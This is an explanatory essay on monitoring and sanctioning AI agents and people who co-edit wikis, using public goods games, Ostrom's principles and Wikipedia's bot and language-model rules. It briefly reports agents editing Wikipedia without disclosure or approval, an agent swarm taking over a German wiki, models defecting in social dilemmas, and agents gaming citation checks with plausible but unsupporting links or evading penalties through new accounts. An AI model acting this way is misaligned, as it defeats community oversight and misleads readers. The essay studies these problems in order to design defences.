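# Monitoring and enforcing cooperative norms where people and AI agents share information systems

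## The proposal and the setting

Wikis, code repositories and online forums are shared information systems, which many participants read and many of them also add to. They stay useful while most participants follow some common rules, such as that a statement should match its source, or that a program posting on someone's behalf should disclose that it is a program. For most of these systems' history, the participants were people, helped by simple scripts. AI agents, which act on their own in pursuit of a goal, now take part too. One proposal for keeping these mixed groups cooperative is to monitor everyone's conduct all the time, with AI agents doing much of the monitoring.

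### A shared encyclopedia

An online encyclopedia that both people and AI agents edit can serve as an example. A history teacher writes about her region in the evenings. A university library runs an agent that updates population figures when a census office publishes new ones. A hotel company runs another agent, with instructions to keep the articles on its resort towns attractive and up to date. The library and the hotel company are operators, meaning they run an agent and could be held responsible for it. The encyclopedia has three rules: the source cited for a sentence must support it, an agent's account must disclose that it is an agent and name its operator, and nobody may write about their own business without declaring the interest.

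This encyclopedia is invented, and it is more permissive than Wikipedia, which has more than 67 million articles across 300 languages, according to Greig (2026) in *Wikimedia Foundation*. Wikipedia lets bots edit if their operators disclose them and community editors approve them. But Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that a March 2026 guideline bars text generated by language models from new and existing articles in the English edition, though editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's cofounder, says in AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that agents could usefully alert editors to niche news but that "you can't really trust it enough" to edit directly.

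Even when agents are banned, someone has to monitor for those that ignore the ban. In 2026, OpenAI agents tried to edit Wikipedia without disclosure or approval, and a swarm of them took over a German wiki, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### Why careful editing is a social dilemma

Careful editing benefits every reader but takes the author time. An author who skips that care leaves the work to whoever has to check the edit. Wiki Education, whose courses bring in about 19% of the new active editors on English Wikipedia, ran into this problem in 2025. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that staff ran 3,078 articles from its programmes through a detector of AI-written text, which flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month reviewing the flagged articles, and cleaning up took far more time than the editors had probably spent writing. Only 7% of the flagged articles had fake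 sources. More than two-thirds had a problem that takes longer to catch, where a plausible sentence cited a real and relevant source that didn't contain the claim.

Economists study this structure with the public goods game, an experiment in which each player gains by keeping their money but the group gains when everyone contributes. In a version with hours instead of money, four participants each have ten spare hours. An hour that a participant keeps is worth 1 to that participant alone, while an hour of careful editing is worth 0.4 to each of the four, including the editor, or 1.6 in total. Each participant ends with 0.4 × 40 = 16 if all four spend all their hours editing, and with 10 if nobody edits.

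Suppose the hotel company keeps its ten hours while the other three contribute theirs. It ends with 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22, and the others get 12 each. The company is a free rider because it benefits from the shared resource without contributing. If a second participant also keeps its hours, the two who still contribute end with 8 each, less than the 10 they would have had if nobody had built an encyclopedia.

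In general, a participant who starts with *e* hours and contributes *c* of them receives *e* − *c* + *a* × *C*, where *C* is the total that everyone contributes and *a* is the value of one contributed hour to each participant. The dilemma exists whenever *a* is below 1 but *a* times the number of participants is above 1. Each contributed hour then leaves the contributor worse off (here by 0.6) and the group as a whole better off (here also by 0.6). Adding participants doesn't reduce the contributor's loss. With a thousand participants and the same *a*, the group gains far more from each hour, but the contributor still loses 0.6.

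The standard game understates the encyclopedia's problem in one respect, because its players can only withhold contributions. A participant in an encyclopedia can also profit by damaging it. Suppose the hotel company's agent inserts a flattering paragraph that brings in bookings worth 5, and each of the four participants loses 2 through reduced reliability and repair work. The company gains 3 overall, the other three lose 2 each, and the group as a whole loses 3.

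People write for encyclopedias despite these payoffs, which leave out motives such as interest, pride and a dislike of errors. Whether agents have comparable motives is an empirical question, and the early evidence is discouraging. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent language models consistently defect, meaning that they take the selfish option, when they play a social dilemma once. Editing an encyclopedia is a repeated game with a visible record, so the finding does not predict how agents will behave once they have a reputation to lose. Still, it suggests that nobody should count on goodwill to motivate agents as pride has motivated volunteers.

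### Norms and the means of upholding them

Much of the vocabulary for changing these payoffs comes from computer science, particularly research on normative multi-agent systems, which are groups of autonomous software agents whose designers coordinate them through norms. A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow but that they are able to break, so norms presuppose agents that decide for themselves. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi writes that a rule nobody can violate is a physical barrier (in the workshop proceedings *Coordination, Organizations, Institutions and Norms in Multiagent Systems*, edited by Noriega and Sensoy, 2015).

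Designers sometimes prefer regimentation, which means building the system so that a forbidden act is impossible. The encyclopedia's software can refuse to save any new paragraph without a citation, so nobody needs to watch for uncited additions. But requiring a citation doesn't ensure that the cited source supports the text, and most of Wiki Education's flagged articles failed on that point. The rule that sources must support the text therefore has to remain a norm, and somebody has to find out who breaks it.

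*Monitoring norms*, a 2018 survey by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, uses "monitoring" for the whole process of determining whether an individual adheres to a set of norms. For a shared information system, it helps to split this process in two. *Monitoring*, in the narrower sense, is observing what participants do, for example by logging each edit or running it through a detector. *Verification* is establishing whether an observed act, claim or report is what it appears to be and whether it breaks a norm, for example by opening a cited source and reading it. The split is useful because the two parts take such different amounts of effort that a program can monitor thousands of edits in the time a person takes to verify one.

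*Enforcement* means attaching consequences to violations. A *sanction* is a consequence that penalizes the violator, such as a warning, a rate limit, a fine or removal. In the numerical example, the company gains 6 by holding back while the others contribute (22 instead of 16), so a certain penalty worth more than 6 would make contributing the better choice. When detection is uncertain, the penalty has to be larger.

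### The commonwealth proposal

*A Case for Coevolution*, a preprint dated 30 March 2026, has a much wider scope than one encyclopedia. It proposes an "informational and cognitive commonwealth" that people and AI agents would join voluntarily. Members would share what they know openly and on fair terms out of rational self-interest, because the arrangement would make each of them more adaptable and better off in the long run.

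The preprint's abstract mainly argues that groups are better at discovery and adaptation when they keep their exploration diverse and the barriers to exchanging information low. It bases this claim on principles from information theory, adaptive systems and collective intelligence. It then says that such systems have historically been hard to sustain because incentives gradually erode transparency and trust. Monitoring comes last and is presented more tentatively, among the "emerging opportunities" that the work examines. The idea is that advanced artificial agents make possible new forms of verification that could remedy this erosion. The abstract gives no mechanism, price or error rate for this, so the idea is best read as a suggestion.

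In the proposal's account, agents would join the commonwealth because they benefit from it, but that benefit doesn't explain why they would keep cooperating. Suppose the commonwealth leaves every member better off than it would be without one. In the example above, each member gets 16 instead of 10, so a rational agent has a good reason to want the encyclopedia to exist. But it has no reason to contribute, because it can get 22 by not contributing. In this proposal, monitoring has to provide most of the incentive to contribute, so the suggestion to monitor is more important to the scheme than its wording implies.

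The hope is that software could do the work that occupied half of Wiki Education's staff for a month, so that the encyclopedia could check every edit instead of a sample. Wiki Education took a step in this direction in late 2025, when it began running participants' edits through its detector almost in real time and emailing participants whose edits were flagged. From earlier trends, the staff had expected about 25% of participants to add AI-written text to live articles, but only 5% did. This is encouraging, although the 25% was a projection, there was no comparison group, and new training material was introduced at the same time as the alerts. The detector also only recognises machine-written prose, so people still did the more laborious work of checking edits against their sources.

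Someone has to pay for verification, even when it is cheap. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that markets systematically underprovide it, because the knowledge and tools for checking things benefit many parties who never paid for them. Firms have a reason to keep their records of rare failures private, since those records give them a competitive advantage. In the encyclopedia, an hour spent checking other participants' edits is also a contribution to the common pot, and participants are similarly tempted to leave it to others.

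### What lasting commons have in common

The idea that watching one another can sustain voluntary cooperation long predates AI agents, and the best evidence for it comes from fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared cases in which the users of such resources had managed them on their own, some for a very long time, and set out eight design principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share. Many scholars had presumed that users could not organise themselves and that a government or a private owner had to step in.

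Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles against 91 later studies, from which they coded 77 separate cases. They split three of the principles in two. For each principle, they divided the number of cases that fit the theory by the number that did not. A case fit if the principle was present and management succeeded, or if it was absent and management failed. The table gives their ratios, with a rough translation of each principle into the encyclopedia's terms.

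| Design principle | Fitting cases per non-fitting case | In the encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear boundaries around the users | 5.3 | It is clear which accounts may edit |
| 1B. Clear boundaries around the resource | 2.2 | It is clear which pages the rules cover |
| 2A. Rules fit local conditions | 5.0 | Medical articles need stronger sources than match results |
| 2B. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 10.0 | Operators who draw most from the articles do most of the upkeep |
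| 3. Users can take part in changing the rules | 2.8 | Editors vote on the citation policy |
| 4A. Monitors are present | 3.8 | Someone checks edits and the state of articles |
| 4B. Monitors are users, or accountable to them | 11.7 | Editors can question and replace the checkers |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 2.3 | A warning comes first, then a rate limit, then removal |
| 6. Cheap, quick dispute resolution | 3.2 | An editor can contest a deletion within days |
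| 7. Outside authorities respect users' right to organise | 2.2 | Governments leave the community free to set its own rules |
| 8. Layers of nested organisation | 2.0 | Subject groups handle their own pages, a central body the rest |

The rows on monitoring bear on the commonwealth proposal. There is moderate support for having monitors, and the strongest support on the list is for having monitors who answer to the users. Cox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two forests in the hills of Nepal that had hired guards. In one, the households that used the forest paid the guards and supervised them. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and overextraction was becoming a problem by the end of the study. An AI verifier looks much more like the guards in the second forest if a distant company operates it and the editors can neither question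 nor dismiss it.

The ratio of 11.7 rests on 38 cases, of which only three failed to fit, so coding a few cases differently would change it substantially. The cases are also observational, and causation can run in the other direction. In a study of 95 Indian forests that the review discusses, villages with guards had worse forests, apparently because people hire guards when a forest is already in poor condition. Some critics add that sanctions are unnecessary where social ties are strong, an objection that is more convincing for a village than for accounts that have never interacted.

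The principles also fit information systems inexactly. A fish that one boat catches is gone for the others, whereas reading an article uses nothing up. Careless participants instead use up checkers' time and readers' trust. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one recent adaptation of the principles, translates monitoring into the ability to audit where data came from, how models behave, and how much computing power and energy they use. One of the older findings transfers very well, though. In a Peruvian irrigation system, farmers watered one section of land at a time, which saved water and let everyone see who was taking it without extra work. An encyclopedia's public edit history makes contributions visible in much the same way.

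### Open systems with opaque members

Ostrom's work also influenced the computer scientists who study norm-governed agents, though they have concentrated on a setting that is rare in villages. In this setting, which Noriega and Sensoy describe in the preface to their proceedings, agents enter and leave at will, and it may not be known which of them will be active at a given moment. The agents act for different parties, called principals, and may be malevolent or incompetent. They are also opaque, meaning that the system neither controls how they decide nor has access to their internal state. In some systems, people take part alongside them.

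Each of these features weakens something the older arrangements relied on. Dastani and colleagues note that sanctions and stigma generally work in small groups whose members meet repeatedly and know who is who. Those conditions are harder to maintain when members come and go. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a paper from March 2026, points out that Ostrom's monitoring and graduated sanctions both depend on a shared memory of past behaviour. The encyclopedia can escalate from a warning to a rate limit only if the first offence is on record, and an agent that returns under a new account has a clean record.

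When there are many operators, the memory itself is open to dispute. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* observes that ordinary access controls and internal audit logs are enough when one organisation owns all the agents, because the auditor and the operator trust each other. The hotel company and the university library don't have that trust, so each has reason to ask who keeps the log and whether anyone could have altered it.

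Opacity limits how an agent can be checked. An engineer who has a program's formal specification can sometimes prove, before the program runs, that it will follow a rule. The encyclopedia has no specification for the hotel company's agent, so Dastani and colleagues would class the encyclopedia among the open systems that allow only "black-box" checking, which means observing outward behaviour, as it happens or afterwards, and comparing it with the norm. Observing an edit can't show whether the agent read the source or guessed correctly, because the edit is the same in both cases.

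People are opaque too, but a person is worse off after losing an account or a good reputation. Codreanu's *Cooperation After the Algorithm* (2026) stresses that generative AI systems bear no responsibility, incur no liability and have no stake in what follows from their output. A penalty on an agent's account matters only if it changes what the agent does next or reaches the operator behind it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure* suggests giving such systems reliable IDs, which a central body such as a government could help provide. Participants could then refuse, on their own, to deal with any agent that has no verifiable ID or has a history of bad behaviour.

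## Writing rules that can be checked

Checkers can see an agent's edits but not its reasoning, so the encyclopedia's rules have to concern things that show up in the edits. "Be accurate" is an informational principle, meaning a general standard for handling information, and it can't serve as one of these rules. To apply it directly, a checker would already have to know the truth about every resort town and census district.

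### Turning a principle into a test

The encyclopedia's first rule is that every factual claim must cite a page that supports it. Checking whether the cited page contains the claim is easier than checking whether the claim is true. Suppose the library's agent writes that a town has 8,412 residents and cites a census table, but the table lists 8,142. The checker can see that the edit breaks the rule without already knowing anything about the town.

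A usable rule must specify details that the principle leaves open, such as whether a sentence passes if its source supports only two of its three claims, and how closely the wording must match the source. For example, a page that gives "about 8,000" residents supports "roughly 8,000" but not "8,142". The rule should also require whoever adds the text to show that it is supported when people disagree. If checkers had to prove that a sentence lacks support, an agent that writes fifty sentences a minute could create work faster than anyone could finish it.

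This kind of wording also helped Wiki Education deal with university instructors, some of whom were uneasy about relying on an AI detector. Staff shifted the conversation to verifiability, and flagged text could return to Wikipedia if the instructor vouched for its accuracy and could find the specific facts in the cited sources. Students often swore that they had written the text themselves, which is hard to disprove, but anyone with the source can check whether it contains a fact.

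A rule that can be checked may capture only part of the principle behind it. A sentence can faithfully match a source that is wrong. The hotel company's agent can also write a dozen sentences about a beach, each supported by a newspaper article, and still mislead readers by leaving out the sewage spill that closed the beach in August. Catching that omission takes a rule about neutrality and a checker who considers what is missing.

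### Crisp rules and rules of judgement

A rule is crisp if any two competent checkers looking at the same record will reach the same verdict. On Wikipedia, an editor may not reverse other people's edits to an article more than three times in 24 hours. Applying that rule doesn't require deciding who was right, so a program called 3RRBot could scan for violations and report them to administrators. Rules about neutrality and relevance require judgement, so two careful editors can read the same article and disagree about whether a sewage spill deserves a sentence or a section.

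A clear rule can still be hard to check, because the record may lack the fact needed to decide whether someone broke it. For example, a language model either wrote a paragraph or didn't, but reviewers can seldom tell from the paragraph alone. The table applies both tests, agreement and evidence, to some rules that the encyclopedia might adopt.

| Rule | Evidence a checker needs | Would two checkers agree? | Plausible way to uphold it |
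|---|---|---|---|
| At most twenty edits a minute | Timestamps | Yes | Software limit |
| Every new paragraph has a citation | The edit | Yes | Software refuses to save |
| An agent works only on approved tasks | The approval and the edits | Usually | Review, then a block |
| An agent's account names its operator | The account page, and proof of who is acting | Yes, once they know it is an agent | Registration |
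| The cited page supports the claim | The source | Usually | Verification and sanctions |
| No text from a language model | How the author produced the text | Yes, if they knew | Disclosure, detectors and sanctions |
| The article is neutral | The article and the wider literature | Often not | Discussion among editors |

Regimentation, which makes the forbidden act impossible, works best for rules near the top of the table. Software can count edits without error and stop the twenty-first edit before any harm occurs. It can also easily allow exceptions, such as a higher limit for an approved vandalism-fighting bot. Regimentation also suits acts that are hard to undo, such as permanently deleting a page's history. It works badly for rules of judgement, because each mistake by the software blocks a legitimate contribution and the contributor has nobody to argue with.

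An agent can also learn from a refusal what the software checks, and try again. If the encyclopedia rejects a paragraph for lacking a citation, the quickest fix is to attach a plausible link, which satisfies the software but leaves a worse problem for the person who reads the source. Automated checks may also filter out very little. Norman (2026) had meant to propose, in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, that OpenStreetMap's website project be stricter about proposed code changes that fail its automated tests, but when he reviewed the data he found that most of the AI-generated proposals passed.

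Warning people as they act is a compromise between blocking them and punishing them afterwards. Since September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has by default warned people who paste text carrying metadata from a major chatbot. The warning reaches editors who didn't know the rule, but does little to stop operators who strip out the metadata.

### Wikipedia's bot policy

Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, so its bot rules have had longer to develop than almost any other rules for automated participants. As of May 2024, its bot policy set high standards on the grounds that bots can edit far faster than people, that each of their edits gets less scrutiny than a human editor's, and that a faulty or misused bot can cause severe disruption.

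The operator must first disclose the bot by giving it its own account, usually with "Bot" at the end of the name, and prominently identifying themselves on the account's page. The operator is responsible for everything the account does and must repair any damage. A bot may not edit while logged out, because its edits would be unlabeled.

Operators must then get separate approval for each task. They file a public request that states precisely what the bot will do, and they should be editors in good standing with experience of that kind of work. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of technically skilled volunteers whom the community has approved, decides whether the bot is harmless and useful, whether it wastes resources, and whether editors agree that they want the task done. Several of these criteria require judgement, which the approval process concentrates in one decision before the bot starts.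 Afterwards, anyone can check whether the bot is doing what its operator described, which is a much more clear-cut question.

The group will typically approve a short trial first, in which the operator reviews the bot's edits and corrects its mistakes. In *Bot policy/Archive 23* (2008), from the talk page of Wikipedia's bot policy, an editor describes waking to find that a malfunctioning bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours, and suggests a lower speed limit for new bots. Another replies that trials typically stop at 50 or 100 edits, which avoids the question of speed. This is a good reply, because a cap on total edits limits the damage even if nobody notices the malfunction for hours. The bot was making only about eight edits a minute, well under the ceiling of twenty that the 2024 policy gives as the norm for bots without explicit permission to go faster.

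The speed limit is meant instead to let people review edits when they need to, though reviewing every edit still isn't feasible. A bot making twenty edits a minute makes 1,200 an hour, which would take a volunteer twenty hours to check at one minute each. The policy therefore also asks operators to run non-urgent tasks more slowly and to slow down when the servers are busy.

If something goes wrong, other editors should first try the stop button that many bots have on their account page, then talk to the operator. The stop button is only a recommended feature, and it works only if the operator built the bot to respond to it. Administrators can block a bot that lacks approval or acts outside it, which doesn't require the operator to have built anything into the bot.

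The provision on context is perhaps the most instructive. Bots should not make unsupervised changes that would normally need a person's attention. Even spelling corrections count, because an apparent error may be part of a quotation or a name. A bot can be exempted if its operator shows that it will produce no false positives, or if the community agrees to let the task run unsupervised. Bots that revert vandalism run under such an agreement, with an error rate that editors have explicitly accepted. This is a sensible way to automate a rule that requires judgement, because the people who will bear the mistakes decide in advance how many they will tolerate.

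AI agents fit this process less well than scripts do. Approval for each task requires the operator to list the tasks, but an agent with a broad goal picks its own. Trials are also a weaker guide to how an agent will behave later. A simple script run on similar pages will probably keep behaving as it did in the trial, but an agent may not if it moves to a new subject or its operator switches to another model. Even if every edit has the same independent chance of error, a bot with no errors in 50 trial edits could still have a true error rate of almost 6% (at 95% confidence), or about 3% after 100 clean edits.

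### English Wikipedia's rule on language models

The bot policy governs how automated accounts operate. A separate rule covers text from language models, including text that a person pastes in. Volunteer editors accepted the current form of this rule on 20 March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair explains that the previous version barred people only from using a model to create whole new articles.

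Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models bans using them to generate or rewrite text, with two exceptions. Editors may accept a model's suggestions on their own writing if a human reviews them and the model adds no new content. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia.

The community made the first exception more precise. A copy of the guideline from 22 March allows a model to suggest "refinements", which could cover almost any change. By 27 March, when Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted the text, it allowed only "basic copyedits". Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which explains the rules but is not itself a rule, describes these as fixes to spelling, punctuation, capitals and simple formatting, plus minimal changes of style such as splitting an overlong sentence. Anything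 that requires fundamental rephrasing counts as rewriting. Some cases are still borderline, but two editors who compare a draft with the published version should now usually agree on whether the changes are allowed.

Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation sets the conditions for the translation exception. The editor must know both languages well enough to confirm the translation. They must also remove anything the model invented, check that the translated text fairly reflects the original article's sources, and follow the usual procedures, including attribution. A raw machine translation may stay in a draft if it is labeled as needing review by someone who knows both languages. An agent acting alone can't meet these conditions, because the guideline requires a skilled human reviewer.

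The rule is hard to enforce because checkers rarely know how an author produced a paragraph. Under the main guideline, editors need more evidence than style before they impose sanctions, since some people write like language models. They are advised to consider the person's recent edits and whether the text complies with Wikipedia's core content policies. In disputed cases, checkers therefore still have to compare the text with its sources.

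Once editors are certain or nearly certain that text is AI-generated, they may act without identifying a specific error, and whoever wants to keep the text has to show that it complies. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content extends this to a person's whole history of AI use. It applies if editors have blocked the person for AI use, the person admits to it and agrees to a clean-up, a noticeboard discussion approves, or the person is inactive (no more than five article edits in the past 30 days). The edits must also match, in timing and pattern, others that are very likely AI-generated. Edits from before 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, are very unlikely to qualify. Anyone may restore removed text after checking it against its sources.

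This presumption saves labour but reduces accuracy. In most of the articles that Wiki Education flagged, nearly every cited sentence failed verification. Removing all the flagged articles would therefore have been right much more often than not, but it would also have removed the minority that had no such failure. Whether the presumption is worthwhile depends on how many volunteers can check sources and whether people restore the good material.

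### A published rule without enforcement

A rule can be precise, public and easy to check without being binding, as robots.txt shows. A website's owner places this file at a standard address to tell crawlers, the programs that download pages automatically, which parts of the site to avoid. For example, the file might bar one named crawler from every page in a drafts folder. The site's logs record each request, so the owner can check whether a crawler that gave that name fetched a draft.

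The file does not stop the download. A crawler complies with it only if the operator has programmed it to, and the server will deliver the page either way unless the owner has separately configured a block. A crawler can also give a false name, a weakness that cryptographic identification is meant to address. The file is therefore a norm that any owner can monitor by reading the logs, but breaking it carries no sanction.

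Wikipedia's bot policy contains a comparable restriction, with stronger incentives to comply. Bots may not download large portions of the encyclopedia by requesting many individual pages. The policy directs their operators to complete copies of the database instead, so an operator with an honest purpose has little reason to break the rule. An operator who also has an editing account can lose it for doing so, but this threat is nearly as ineffective as robots.txt against an anonymous crawler that never edits.

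Norman, discussing AI policies for software projects, remarks that documents only help people who are willing to be helped, and that people who submit low-effort contributions are unlikely to read them. Written policies in general have this limitation. A clear rule is still useful against people who won't read it, because administrators can act on it without arguing their grounds afresh each time.

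### Common rules or separate ones

The encyclopedia could hold the history teacher and the two agents to the same rules, or write extra ones for agents. Common rules are easier to apply because a checker doesn't need to know who or what made an edit. Wikipedia's bot policy includes a common rule for disputes about high-speed or large-scale editing. If such edits go against consensus, or contain errors that an attentive person wouldn't make, the editing has to stop or the account may be blocked, whether the edits were made by a bot, a person with a script or an unaided person.

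Separate rules make sense where agents differ from people, as they do in speed and in having an operator who can answer for them. Naming agents explicitly also removes the excuse that general rules don't seem to cover them. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) describes a chat network that relied on general provisions. Bots needed permission from the people running a channel to join it, and staff were to assume that a language model might take any action its surrounding software allowed. Together with a power to ban misconfigured software, these provisions ruled out two popular kinds of agent, OpenClaw and Hermes. People kept deploying them, and several wrote to the network, apparently believing that the policy didn't affect their software.

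Wikipedia's editors had a similar argument after they blocked TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that had been writing articles. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that some thought the existing rule on "bot-like editing" already applied to agents, while others objected that an agent could be a concern without editing quickly or in bulk, and that this one had kept to a human pace. The bot policy defines a bot by whether a person still has to make decisions after launch, which seems to cover such an agent at any speed. But a rule that needs this much interpretation isn't crisp, and one sentence about autonomous agents would settle whether it applies to them.

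Common rules would be less useful if people stopped following them once they learned that some members were machines. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested whether this happens with a public goods game. Each group had three people and one simple program, which the experimenters labelled as a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the four. Each contributed token thus returned 0.375 to each player, close to the 0.4 in the encyclopedia example. Depending on the group, the program contributed all its tokens, none of them, or the previous round's average.

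Based on earlier research, the team had predicted that groups with an AI label would cooperate less. Among the 236 participants in the final sample, contributions began at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to around 30 to 40 under either label. The estimated difference between the labels was 0.4 tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 tokens lower under the AI label to 2.95 higher. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to disregard, put it within 5 tokens either way. People's own contributions in the previous round, and those of the rest of their group, did predict how much they contributed.

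The participants then played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They believed their partner came from the earlier group, but the partner was software that always cooperated. People who had contributed more in the first game were more likely to cooperate in the second, and again the label made no detectable difference.

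These results are reassuring about one specific situation, in which players were anonymous, couldn't punish one another and saw only the group's total. They therefore couldn't tell what the supposed AI had contributed, and its behaviour had no significant effect. Groups with a program that gave nothing contributed about as much as groups with one that gave everything. If people didn't respond to a member that never contributed, it is unsurprising that they didn't respond to its label. Some players (18.6%) said they had doubted the description of their group, but excluding them didn't change the main result. The team chose the 5-token margin without preregistering it. The analysis treats participants as independent observations, although the three people in each group reacted to one another, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the interval implies.

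The team thinks the result may be explained by participants being unable to see who did what, but in an encyclopedia with a public edit history, anyone can see which account made each edit. Research on more identifiable partners is less encouraging. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), a review that shares two authors with the experiment, describes a recurrent "machine penalty", in which people often cooperate less with a partner they believe to be artificial. Studies also find that people are more willing to exploit machines and feel less guilty about it. In a 2019 experiment that the review discusses, bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the advantage disappeared when the experimenters disclosed that the partner was a bot.

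The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Much of the evidence for the machine penalty comes from studies that pair one person with one machine, whereas in the experiment people were a majority and nobody could single out the program. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the human majority may have softened the effect, since earlier work found a penalty in groups where participants thought all their partners were machines. Nobody has yet run the comparison that would be most useful for an encyclopedia, in which the same mixed groups play once seeing only the totals and once seeing each member's contributions.

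Until someone does, the encyclopedia should expect its disclosure rule to have a downside. Editors may take less care over an honestly labelled agent's work, or feel less obliged to return its help, which gives operators who foresee this a reason to leave the label off. The encyclopedia should still keep the label on the account, because without it nobody could find the operator of a faulty agent. But it should hide the label during the first check, so that the checker sees only the sentence and its source and applies the same test to the library's agent as to the history teacher.

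Sanctions may also help. In work that both papers cite, rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they took to be machines. Punishment alone increased cooperation, but only using both closed the gap in cooperation between partners taken to be machines and those taken to be human.

The asymmetry also affects what operators ask of their agents. The review notes that delegation can make dishonesty easier, because a machine may carry out an instruction that a human assistant would refuse. A hotel manager who would hesitate to tell an employee to delete mention of the sewage spill from an article might hesitate less with an agent. Wikipedia's rule that operators are responsible for their bots' contributions suits this case because it makes the manager responsible for the deletion.

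## Working out how much checking is enough

Making the hotel manager responsible for the agent's deletion changes little if nobody notices the deletion. The encyclopedia's volunteers can't verify every edit, so they have to choose how many to check and how heavily to penalise the violations they find. A heavier penalty can make up for less checking, but only up to a point.

### Deterring a single violation

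Suppose the hotel company could gain *g* from a misleading paragraph. If its agent adds the paragraph, checkers impose a penalty of *s* on the company with probability *p* (the true positive rate). Checkers also make mistakes, so a participant who follows the rule has a probability *q* (the false positive rate) of receiving the same penalty.

On average, the company ends with *g* − *ps* if it breaks the rule and −*qs* if it complies. Compliance therefore pays at least as well when

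(*p* − *q*)*s* ≥ *g*

Suppose a participant gains 10 by breaking a norm, and checkers catch one violator in five. If the checkers never penalise compliant participants, the penalty has to be at least 50 to deter violations. If they wrongly penalise 5% of compliant participants, it has to be at least about 67, and at 10% it has to be at least 100. At 20%, no penalty is large enough, because participants are equally likely to be penalised whether or not they break the norm.

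Heavier penalties also hurt compliant participants more. With a penalty of 67 and a false positive rate of 5%, someone who never breaks the rule loses 3.3 on average each time. The history teacher, who has no bookings to gain, may decide editing isn't worth it.

Both probabilities depend on how many edits the encyclopedia checks and how good the checks are. Let *m* be the share of edits that it checks, *t* the share of violations that a check catches, and *f* the share of compliant edits that a check wrongly condemns. Then *p* = *mt* and *q* = *mf*, so the smallest share of edits that deters the company is

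*m* = *g* / ((*t* − *f*)*s*)

If a check catches 80% of violations and wrongly condemns 20% of compliant edits, applying it to a quarter of all edits gives the rates used above (*p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.05). With a penalty of 100, volunteers would only have to check one edit in six to deter the company. With a penalty of 20, they would have to check five in six, and a penalty of 15 wouldn't be enough even if they checked every edit. Penalties on agents are often limited to low values like these, because an operator who can easily open a new account can abandon the old one.

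Making checks more accurate can help more than checking more edits. Suppose a second volunteer rereads each edit that the first one flags, and the encyclopedia penalises only if both agree. If their errors are independent, they will together catch 64% of violations and wrongly flag 4% of compliant edits. The gap between those rates is still 60 percentage points, so the same penalty deters the company, but the compliant participant's risk of being penalised falls from 5% to 1%. Two copies of the same language model would probably share many of their errors, so using them as the two readers would help much less.

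Faster checking can also lower the penalty needed to deter cheating. The condition assumes that the company keeps its gain even when it is penalized. If checkers remove the paragraph before it brings in any bookings, cheating yields 10 only in the 80% of cases they miss, and the penalty needed falls from 67 to about 53.

This analysis assumes that the company knows the odds, cares only about averages and controls what its agent does. It also assumes that *g* is known, but a penalty that deters a company that would gain 10 won't deter a rival resort that would gain 50.

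### When participants meet again

A fixed penalty needs someone with the power to impose it. Participants who deal with each other repeatedly can instead stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. Game theorists often study this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. After each round, the game continues with probability *δ*.

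Suppose both players cooperate until a violation comes to light and then defect for good, a strategy known as grim trigger. A player who defects once gains 1, by getting 3 instead of 2. If the violation comes to light, which happens with probability *p*, the player then loses 1 in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 2. The expected number of later rounds is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so cooperation holds when

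*p* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 1, or equivalently *δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *p*)

At *δ* = 0.8 the players can expect four more rounds, so at least one violation in four has to be detected. If they can expect 99 more rounds, detecting one in 99 is enough. If they expect less than one more round (*δ* below 0.5), even detecting every violation is not enough.

There is reason to concentrate checks on accounts that operators don't plan to keep for long, because those operators have less to lose if they are caught. The university library expects to run its agent for years, so occasional checks should be enough to keep it honest. An account that someone opens for one summer's advertising campaign needs much closer attention. But only operators know when they plan to leave the encyclopedia, so an agent with a long, clean record could still cheat in its final week.

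The calculation makes several other assumptions. Neither player knows which round will be the last, since a known last round would give both a reason to defect in it, and then in the round before. Both care about later rounds as much as the current one, apart from the chance that the game ends. The victim of an undetected violation doesn't notice the loss. That would be odd between two people, but it is plausible in an encyclopedia, where thousands of readers share the harm. Nobody can escape by changing names, and there are no false alarms.

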